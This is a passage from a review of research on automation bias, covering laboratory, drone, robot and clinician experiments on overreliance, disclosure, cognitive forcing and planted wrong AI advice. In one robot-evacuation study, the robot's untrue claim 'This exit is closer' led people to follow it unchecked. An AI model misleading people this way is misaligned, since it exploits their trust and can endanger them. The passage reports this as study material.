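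The effect looked much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose an action. In medicine, that would be the difference between software that marks a suspicious shadow and software that recommends a biopsy. Average tau in this group was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so there is very little evidence for the −0.90, the most striking number in the meta-analysis.

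Rankings also leave out the size of an effect. In an experiment with two conditions, a statistically significant difference gives a tau of +1 or −1 however small it is, and a large difference counts as zero if it misses significance because there were few participants. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence only about the direction of the trade-off, and a manufacturer can't use it to judge whether an improvement will do more harm through missed failures than good in routine work.

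Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). In a response to another researcher, they also wrote that they had "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method could support conclusions about the degree of automation.

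Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that features of the simulation and its measures limited what the nuclear study could show. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result, but their objection is fair. An experiment can fail to find an effect because the effect is absent, too few operators took part to detect it, or the automation never failed in a way that forced them to take over. Still, the nuclear study is much closer to real work than most of the experiments it challenges, and confidence in the lumberjack effect should be lower for experts than for students.

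### Recent experiments with drones

Several recent experiments with simulated drones help to show which features of a failure affect people's behaviour, though none directly repeats the 1993 complacency study. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. False alarms are usually more noticeable, which might explain why people react to the two differently, so the researchers made both equally conspicuous.

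Participants' trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid was prone to misses or to false alarms, but they behaved differently in each case. They acted on alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and more readily took silence as a sign of safety when it was prone to false alarms. Both adjustments are sensible. For example, an aid that gives too many alarms seldom stays silent when there is a real threat. The participants seem to have learned which of the aid's signals to believe, which a questionnaire about overall trust would not have shown.

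People can be worse at judging each machine's reliability when they use several at once. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, found that one unreliable drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. This is disuse, the opposite of the problem in the earlier experiments. If the same thing happens in hospitals, one bad alert system could lead staff to ignore a good one on the same ward.

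Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance*, varied how often and how severely automation failed for drone operators. The effects depended on both frequency and severity, and the researchers warned against drawing general conclusions based only on whether a system fails. Tan and colleagues study a case most older experiments left out, in which a system gradually becomes less reliable without any signal. Operators then have to infer the change from a few scattered errors, as a driver might when light rain turns heavy.

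### From the laboratory to the road

Automation fails far more often in these experiments than in the products people use. The table compares the experiments' failure rates with that of a hypothetical car whose driver-assistance system fails once every 3,300 miles.

| Setting | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 56.25% reliability | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 87.5% reliability | 5 minutes |
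| Skitka, aid wrong on 12 of 100 events | 5 minutes 33 seconds |
| Hypothetical car, driven at 60 mph | 55 hours |

Someone who drives the car for an hour each working day would wait 11 weeks for a failure, while participants in the more reliable of the two 1992 conditions waited five minutes and had good reason to expect another soon. Such frequent failures probably make laboratory participants more alert than real users, so the experiments are likely to understate the share of failures that real users miss. Frequent failures also give participants more reason to distrust the automation, so the experiments may exaggerate disuse.

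Participants, however, lose nothing if they overlook a gauge, so they probably check less than they would if, like pilots, they could die from the mistake. This inflates both kinds of error. Competing tasks also inflate the number of misses, since people in the 1993 experiment missed less when monitoring was their only task. A driver on an empty motorway has less to do than those participants, unless they pick up a phone. On the other hand, people in a laboratory know they are being recorded, and their sessions are too short for the boredom that develops over months. Both make them look more careful than they would be in daily use.

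Nobody has measured these influences well enough to correct for them, so the 41% miss rate in Skitka's experiment is not an estimate for pilots or drivers. The comparison between groups is more informative. Students with and without the aid faced the same events and had equally little at stake, so low motivation alone can't explain why those with the aid missed 41% and those without it missed 3%. Low motivation could still have made the difference larger if it made students especially willing to leave the work to the aid.

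An experimenter can make the test more realistic by letting the automation work perfectly for a long time and then fail once. That first failure is the closest match to what a driver faces after months without trouble, but it yields only one result per person. If 10 out of 20 people miss it, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 27% to 73%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 40% and 60%, an experimenter would need about 97 people in each group, which is feasible with students but very hard with airline pilots. Adding more failures to each session yields more data from fewer people, but everyone who notices the first one then knows that the system can fail. Averaging the later failures with the first is therefore likely to make people look better at catching failures than they would be when a failure surprises them.

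## Experiments on telling users about a system's limits and errors

A system's makers can tell users about its limits in advance, show a confidence level for each case, explain its errors, or program the system to apologise. If disclosure brings trust into line with reliability, people should rely less on the system where it is weak and no less where it is strong, but most experiments test only part of this prediction.

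### Stating limits in advance

A manual or an opening screen can tell users where a system fails. Leaving information out can be dangerous, as when Boeing did not tell 737 MAX pilots about a flight-control function that could push the nose down. But it is less clear how much a general warning helps.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 UK adults the output of software that looks for skin cancer. For each of 15 skin lesions, participants saw a melanoma score, a heat map of the areas that influenced it, and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the software's training data. Before starting, three groups saw examples in which the software was confident, examples in which it was unsure, or one of each, while a fourth group saw none. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening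 an image of the same lesion could greatly change the result.

People who learned of this weakness trusted the software's predictions more than the group that saw no examples, with average trust of 73 out of 100 compared with 67. Perhaps disclosing a flaw made the software seem more honest. This isn't necessarily overtrust, because average trust in every group was statistically indistinguishable from the software's accuracy on the cases people had seen. However, average trust can match accuracy even if people trust the wrong predictions.

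Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in trust calibration, and the introduction explained a further 3%. Part of that gap comes from the way the researchers measured calibration, as the distance between a person's trust and the software's performance on that person's cases. If everyone reported a trust of 70 regardless of what they saw, people whose software was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated and people whose software was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off, even though nobody had learned anything from the cases. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

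Participants never found out which predictions were correct, so they had little chance to learn from experience. They also only gave ratings and didn't have to decide whether to see a doctor, so the experiment can't show whether the warning changed reliance.

### Showing confidence case by case

A confidence display is meant to show users when to be careful, which a general warning leaves them to work out. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with a highly automated car and gave them other tasks to do. Some of them saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision (the time left before they would have hit something). They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet rated the system as more trustworthy, perhaps because they valued a car that showed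 them when to pay attention.

A display of uncertainty takes drivers' attention, though. In a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, Kunze compared a visual display of uncertainty with one that drivers could see in their peripheral vision. The peripheral display took less effort to monitor and kept the benefits for driving and trust.

Telling people how confident an automated aid is doesn't always help them decide when to follow its advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants used an automated aid to pick the best uninhabited vehicle for a task. More transparency about the aid helped them use its advice more accurately, but information about its confidence did not.

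Confidence signals, which researchers have also tried with physicians, work only if the system is unsure when it is about to fail. Suppose a driver catches five out of ten failures without a display. With a display that signals uncertainty, the driver catches 90% of the failures that follow a signal but relaxes when there is none and catches only 20% of the rest. If the signal precedes eight of the ten failures, the driver will catch 7.6 on average. If it precedes only three, the driver will catch 4.1 and would be safer without the display. The signal has to precede more than about 43% of failures to help. These catch rates are invented, but any driver who treats the absence of a signal as reassurance faces the same trade-off.

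### Explaining an error after it happens

People who see a system make mistakes may abandon it even when it performs better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed this in five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first study, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results. Others saw how their own forecasts turned out, both sets, or neither. Each person then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

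Participants who had seen a model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. In three of the four studies that tested this, seeing human forecasts did not significantly reduce confidence in those forecasts. Yet people made larger errors than the model, and their errors were almost twice as large in a task about airline passenger numbers.

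Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than those who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the experimenters had described the model as sophisticated, yet its forecasts of student performance were off by about 23 percentiles on average. Participants' trust in the model may therefore have become more accurate while their choice became worse, because they judged their own forecasts less strictly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

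Explaining why a system might err can also keep people from giving up on it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

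This kind of explanation gives a reason for errors but not their frequency. For example, a student who learns that an aid can mistake shadows for soldiers could excuse every mistake that way, whether the aid is wrong once in 100 pictures or once in three. To judge when to rely on the aid, the student would also need to know its error rate and have some way to recognise pictures in which shadows are likely to cause errors.

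### Apologising for an error

An apology contains no information about how reliable a system is. If it makes people rely on the system more, it improves calibration only when their trust had fallen too far. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested apologies and promises in a simulated office on a computer screen. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while an ordinary sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

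When the robot had led participants to the meeting room by a direct route, 71% followed it in the emergency, compared with 24% when it had taken a roundabout route. An apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference if the robot gave it on arrival at the meeting room. If the robot gave it during the emergency, people followed about as often as they followed the robot that had made no mistake. The message "This exit is closer" also got people to follow the robot, although it wasn't true, and participants didn't check it.

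Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should address its mistake the next time somebody has to decide whether to trust it. Their evidence on timing is stronger for promises than for apologies, because early and late apologies did not differ significantly in their effect. They also excluded the 29% of participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. People who saw no message faced no such test, so the study compared attentive people who saw a message with a mix of attentive and inattentive people who didn't. This difference matters because *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) found that attention strongly influenced whether people followed the robot, although it too found that a delayed apology worked better.

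In the same group's staged fire with a real robot, everyone followed it anyway. The researchers suggested, in an account published by I-Connect007, that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. Because nobody stopped relying on the robot, the experiment could not show whether an apology restores lost reliance, so advice to manufacturers about when a machine should apologise rests mainly on screen simulations.

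### Why explanations of advice can increase overreliance

Many systems explain every piece of advice in the hope that users will notice when the reasoning is bad. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue that people seldom examine each explanation because it takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of the system, and the mere presence of explanations can make it look competent. A wrong answer with an explanation may then be more persuasive than a wrong answer alone.

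*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, which fits the rational view of monitoring. For example, software that circles a suspected fracture on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but a doctor may need as long to assess a list of 20 factors behind a sepsis score as to assess the patient.

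The explanation may also be a poor description of what the software did. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that many explanations come from a simpler model that only approximates the original. A user who finds nothing wrong with such an explanation has not necessarily checked the original model's reasoning. Afroogh and colleagues prefer to have qualified experts test a system's predictions against real outcomes. Such tests would give users better evidence of the system's average reliability, but users would still have to spot individual errors.

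### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts the habit of accepting advice, for instance by making people decide before they see it. Doctors already use versions of this, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system gave advice and an explanation, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

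One forcing design made people answer before they saw the advice, then let them change their answer. A second showed the advice only if they clicked a button, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups either saw the advice and explanation immediately or had no AI. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate advice and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
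|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide before they see the AI's answer over simply delaying that answer.

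Forcing also barely changed the overall score. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. The figures imply that people in the forcing groups answered about 67% of those correctly, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. The five-point gap is a rough estimate and may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing made people reject some good advice as well as bad. With an AI that was wrong on only one question in 100, forcing would then reduce total harm only if a mistake on that question did at least 26 times as much harm as a mistake on any other. That could be true of a missed cancer, but not of most routine alerts.

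Users' dislike of forcing is less well established than later accounts suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but they did not find the task harder. Their average trust and willingness to use the system frequently were not significantly lower either. The stronger evidence of a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Overreliance could itself produce that correlation, since people who accept every answer find the system easy to use and have no reason to dislike it.

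Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient alone.

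Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. One possible reason is that forcing only helps users who can recognise a better answer once they look for it. A person who stops to think about a meal can see the rice on the plate, but a patient's file doesn't show what the patient will do. Another study that *AI Watchdog* describes made checking easier instead, by splitting data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit, which helped them verify the results.

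### What people do and what they say they trust

The disclosures that most clearly changed behaviour came just before people acted. Drivers who were shown an uncertainty symbol had more time to avoid a collision, and participants followed a robot that had just promised to do better. Trust ratings did not reliably reflect these changes. The uncertainty symbol raised trust and made drivers safer, while cognitive forcing reduced agreement with wrong advice without significantly lowering average trust. The only evidence that the warning about skin-cancer software had an effect is a change in ratings.

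A disclosure can change behaviour without improving calibration. The robot's promise and Dzindolet's explanation increased reliance whether or not the system was reliable, so a company could use either to keep customers using a bad product. A fair test would give the same disclosure to users of a good system and users of a bad one, and count how often they accept correct and incorrect advice from each. If the disclosure makes people follow both systems more often, it is persuading them rather than calibrating their trust, even if it is true.

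## Trials with clinicians who receive wrong AI advice

Medical researchers usually study overreliance by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong advice. The clinicians judge a series of cases with help from an AI system, or what they believe is one. The researchers then compare the clinicians' accuracy when the advice is wrong with their accuracy when it is correct or when they have none.

The measured harm from wrong AI advice depends on what a study compares it with. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 points, but a study that never tests them alone can only report the 30-point gap between correct and wrong advice, half of which is the benefit of correct advice.

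### Radiologists reading scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide on next steps in care. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

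| Experience | Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups did almost equally well. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced readers had more than 15 years of experience on average. They resisted wrong suggestions better than the other groups but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. Because the experiment had no unaided readings, the 60-point gap between inexperienced readers' accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions includes any gain from the correct ones.

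A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings, with nine readers examining 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan clean 63% of the time without the software and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions. That group supplied only 30 readings, too few to establish that experience protects readers from wrong advice, especially as Dratsch's experienced readers did follow wrong suggestions.

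Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark an abnormality. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the software and 39% with it. These were omission errors, and the drop resembles the one among Skitka's students when their aid failed to announce an event.

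### Biased predictions with and without explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they were systematically biased. Half of the participants also saw an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

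Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Biased predictions lowered it to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%. That gain was not statistically significant (95% CI, −2.7 to 7.2 points).

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations showed the model relying entirely on areas of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition, and that the team had expected participants to notice. Two-thirds of participants had not known that patient demographics could systematically bias AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so many may not have known what a strange-looking image meant. Most of the lost accuracy came from participants diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have.

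Explanations in words may work better, depending on their form. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with advice from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. A reader can check each reasoning step against the scan and the patient's history, but a list may include the right answer without giving any reason to choose it.

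### Physicians with training in AI

Jabbour's participants had little preparation for faulty AI. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

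Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional reference sources or both. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the answers. Their rubric covered the accuracy of the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the quality of the proposed diagnostic steps.

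The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group whose advice included errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

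These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower accuracy on the other three, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points, twice the average. On the same assumption, the misled group still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the faulty cases. When they did, they had either rejected the wrong advice or never read it, since using the model was optional.

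Wrong AI advice still affected the physicians despite their training. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm.

### The same wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

Qazi's trial may only show the effect of wrong information in general. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's notes may also mislead a physician. Both groups in the trial had a language model and differed only in whether its advice contained errors, so the trial can't show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

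To test whether physicians overtrust AI in particular or advice in general, a trial would need a control group that receives the same wrong recommendations under a human expert's name. If physicians lose as much accuracy with the human's advice as with the AI's, the effect is not specific to AI. Any additional loss with the AI's advice is due to automation. A third group with no advice would show how much each kind of advice lowers accuracy.

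In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians reading chest X-rays respond differently to advice from AI and advice from a human. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. The supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect accuracy in either group.

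Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but did not rely on it any less. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) found a similar mismatch among clinicians, mostly nurses, who trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust could therefore conclude that they are sceptical of AI even though they follow its bad advice.

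Gaube's result supports the objection, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the source. In a follow-up with the same materials but only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from AI, so the supposed source can matter. Neither study used a language model, so the question remains open for those models, whose fluent answers might persuade people more than a short note does.

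Even if doctors treat human and machine advice alike, the two can come at different points in a diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may offer a diagnosis before they have formed a view. A fault in a widely used model can also affect patients in hundreds of hospitals, rather than one patient at a time as a colleague's mistake does.

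### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In June 2026 the team in Pakistan published a trial of a remedy, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians had at least ten hours of training in using language models, according to the trial's listing on Decentrialz. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups received the errors, and one also received a "nudge", a cue that steers people's behaviour but leaves them free to choose.

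The nudge had two parts. The first, an accuracy anchor, showed physicians how well ChatGPT had scored on a benchmark, so that they wouldn't expect it to be right every time. The second, a signal beside each recommendation, showed where to be careful. Three language models from different families rated the recommendation's accuracy, and physicians saw the average as a number and a traffic-light colour.

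Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw the recommendations alone. That is about half of the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, but the two trials used different models and different physicians, so the nudge did not necessarily undo half of the harm. The trial tested the anchor and the traffic light together. The traffic light probably contributed more to the improvement, because the anchor was the same for good and bad recommendations and so did not help physicians tell them apart.

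Deliberate errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If researchers replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, three independent models will often disagree with it. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may make it too, because they learned from much of the same medical literature. The light would then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. A trial using ChatGPT's natural errors would show how often that happens.

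### Why planted errors nearly guarantee a loss

AI advice looks harmful in these trials partly because the researchers decide how often it is wrong. Suppose doctors alone are right in a share *d* of cases and the AI is right in a share *a*. The share of cases where only the AI is right, minus the share where only the doctor is right, equals *a* − *d*. If doctors switch to the AI's answer in a share *s* of each kind of case, their accuracy changes by *s*(*a* − *d*).

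For example, suppose doctors are right 75% of the time and switch to the AI's answer in half of the cases where they disagree with it. They will gain 7.5 percentage points in accuracy from an AI that is right 90% of the time, but lose 12.5 points if an experimenter makes half of its advice wrong. They can avoid the loss only by switching more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. A hospital can therefore learn more from a trial that reports both of these switching rates than from one that reports only the overall loss.

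In trials without planted errors, the formula's *s* can be roughly estimated as the share of the model's lead over unaided clinicians that clinicians gain by using it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians but designed a procedure for using the model. The clinician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Some clinicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own and others after.

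| | Clinicians without the model | Model alone | Clinicians with the model | Share of the model's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median scores) | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first (mean scores) | 75% | 87% | 82% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first (mean scores) | 75% | 87% | 85% | 83% |

Physicians in Goh's trial scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone did much better, so their main problem was disuse. Clinicians in Everett's trial gained far more, and whether they saw the model's analysis before or after giving their own first answer made no significant difference. The scores without the model were the first answers of clinicians who then saw its analysis. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of these clinicians' gain may come from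 having a second look.

Everett and colleagues also checked for harm in the clinician-first group. After clinicians consulted the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Most of the decreases were a single point.

When clinicians decided first, the model tended to adopt their view, so its agreement was not necessarily an independent second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's analysis 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the model went first.

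### Weighing harm against benefit

Jabbour's experiment lets us estimate directly how often a system can give bad advice and still be useful. Without explanations, clinicians gained 2.9 points from the standard model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. The gain and loss balance when the model is biased for about 20% of patients, or about 33% with explanations. The 20% figure is close to the one-in-five failure rate at which the aid in Skitka's flight simulation would have stopped raising the total score.

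If the model were biased for one patient in ten, overall accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, but accuracy for those patients would fall by 11.3 points. If they all belonged to one group, such as people over 80, a hospital could improve its average accuracy while becoming less accurate for that group.

The balance also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) did not correct the system's own errors in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses in all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half.

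The AI assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 38% of consultations, but doctors still included a correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant than without it (74.6% versus 62.3% of consultations, after adjustment). The doctors without the assistant also had no reference sources, so the comparison favours the AI. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

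When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for doctors who couldn't see it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors would apparently have made many of the assistant's errors anyway, so counting how often they agree with wrong advice can greatly exaggerate its influence. Planted errors are different because researchers can put them in cases that doctors would otherwise have solved.

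The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, by 8 points. Part of this contrast may be an artefact of how the researchers rated difficulty. They counted a case as hard if doctors without the assistant did badly on it, so a case on which those doctors were merely unlucky would count as hard and make the assistant look helpful.

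### AI advice in live care

Sánchez reports that Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in routine breast screening to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The radiologists in the trial did similar work to Dratsch's, so AI support can be beneficial overall even when radiologists tend to follow its wrong suggestions, if the software is good enough.

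In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, software that marks possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, which can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But another study found that endoscopists did worse without such software after they had used it routinely. In both studies, the software points to something a doctor can inspect at once, whereas a suggested diagnosis is harder to check.

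*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model that commented on the whole consultation. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a GPT-4o tool in the patient record. The tool analysed what the officer had entered and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns.

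The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the failure rate was lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimates ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The officers with the tool wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

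Six family physicians reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts. They judged 918 pieces of advice to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 634 of those must have concerned good advice, which the officers had presumably ignored or followed only in part. Disuse of good advice was therefore a much bigger problem in these clinics than overtrust.

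### From written cases to patients

In Kenya, 4% of the advice was unsafe, far below the error rates in the experiments. Researchers made a quarter of the advice wrong in Gaube's study, 30% in the main part of Dratsch's, and half in Qazi's. As in the flight simulations, such frequent errors may make participants warier than real users. But the experiments probably overstate the total harm, because they contain far more mistakes and place them in cases that clinicians could have solved.

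Written cases also differ from real consultations. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, slightly more than the median consultation of 11 minutes in the Kenyan clinics, but they didn't have to examine anyone or take a history. But in practice a doctor can order another test or see the patient again, which may catch a wrong diagnosis before it does harm. None of the trials with planted errors measured what happened to patients, and it isn't known how points lost on a diagnostic rubric translate into illness or deaths.

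Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous advice in real patients' care, but they could use Cusacovich's method in a clinic by generating advice for every patient, showing it to a random half of the clinicians, and having experts identify the errors in it afterwards. If clinicians who see a wrong recommendation make that mistake more often than clinicians who don't see it, the difference is the harm the advice caused. The researchers would need about 143 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the Spanish simulation. At the Kenyan rate of 42 per 1,000, experts would need to review about 6,800 red alerts, and more if some clinicians are consistently more careful than others.

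## Studies and surveys of people using automation in daily work and driving

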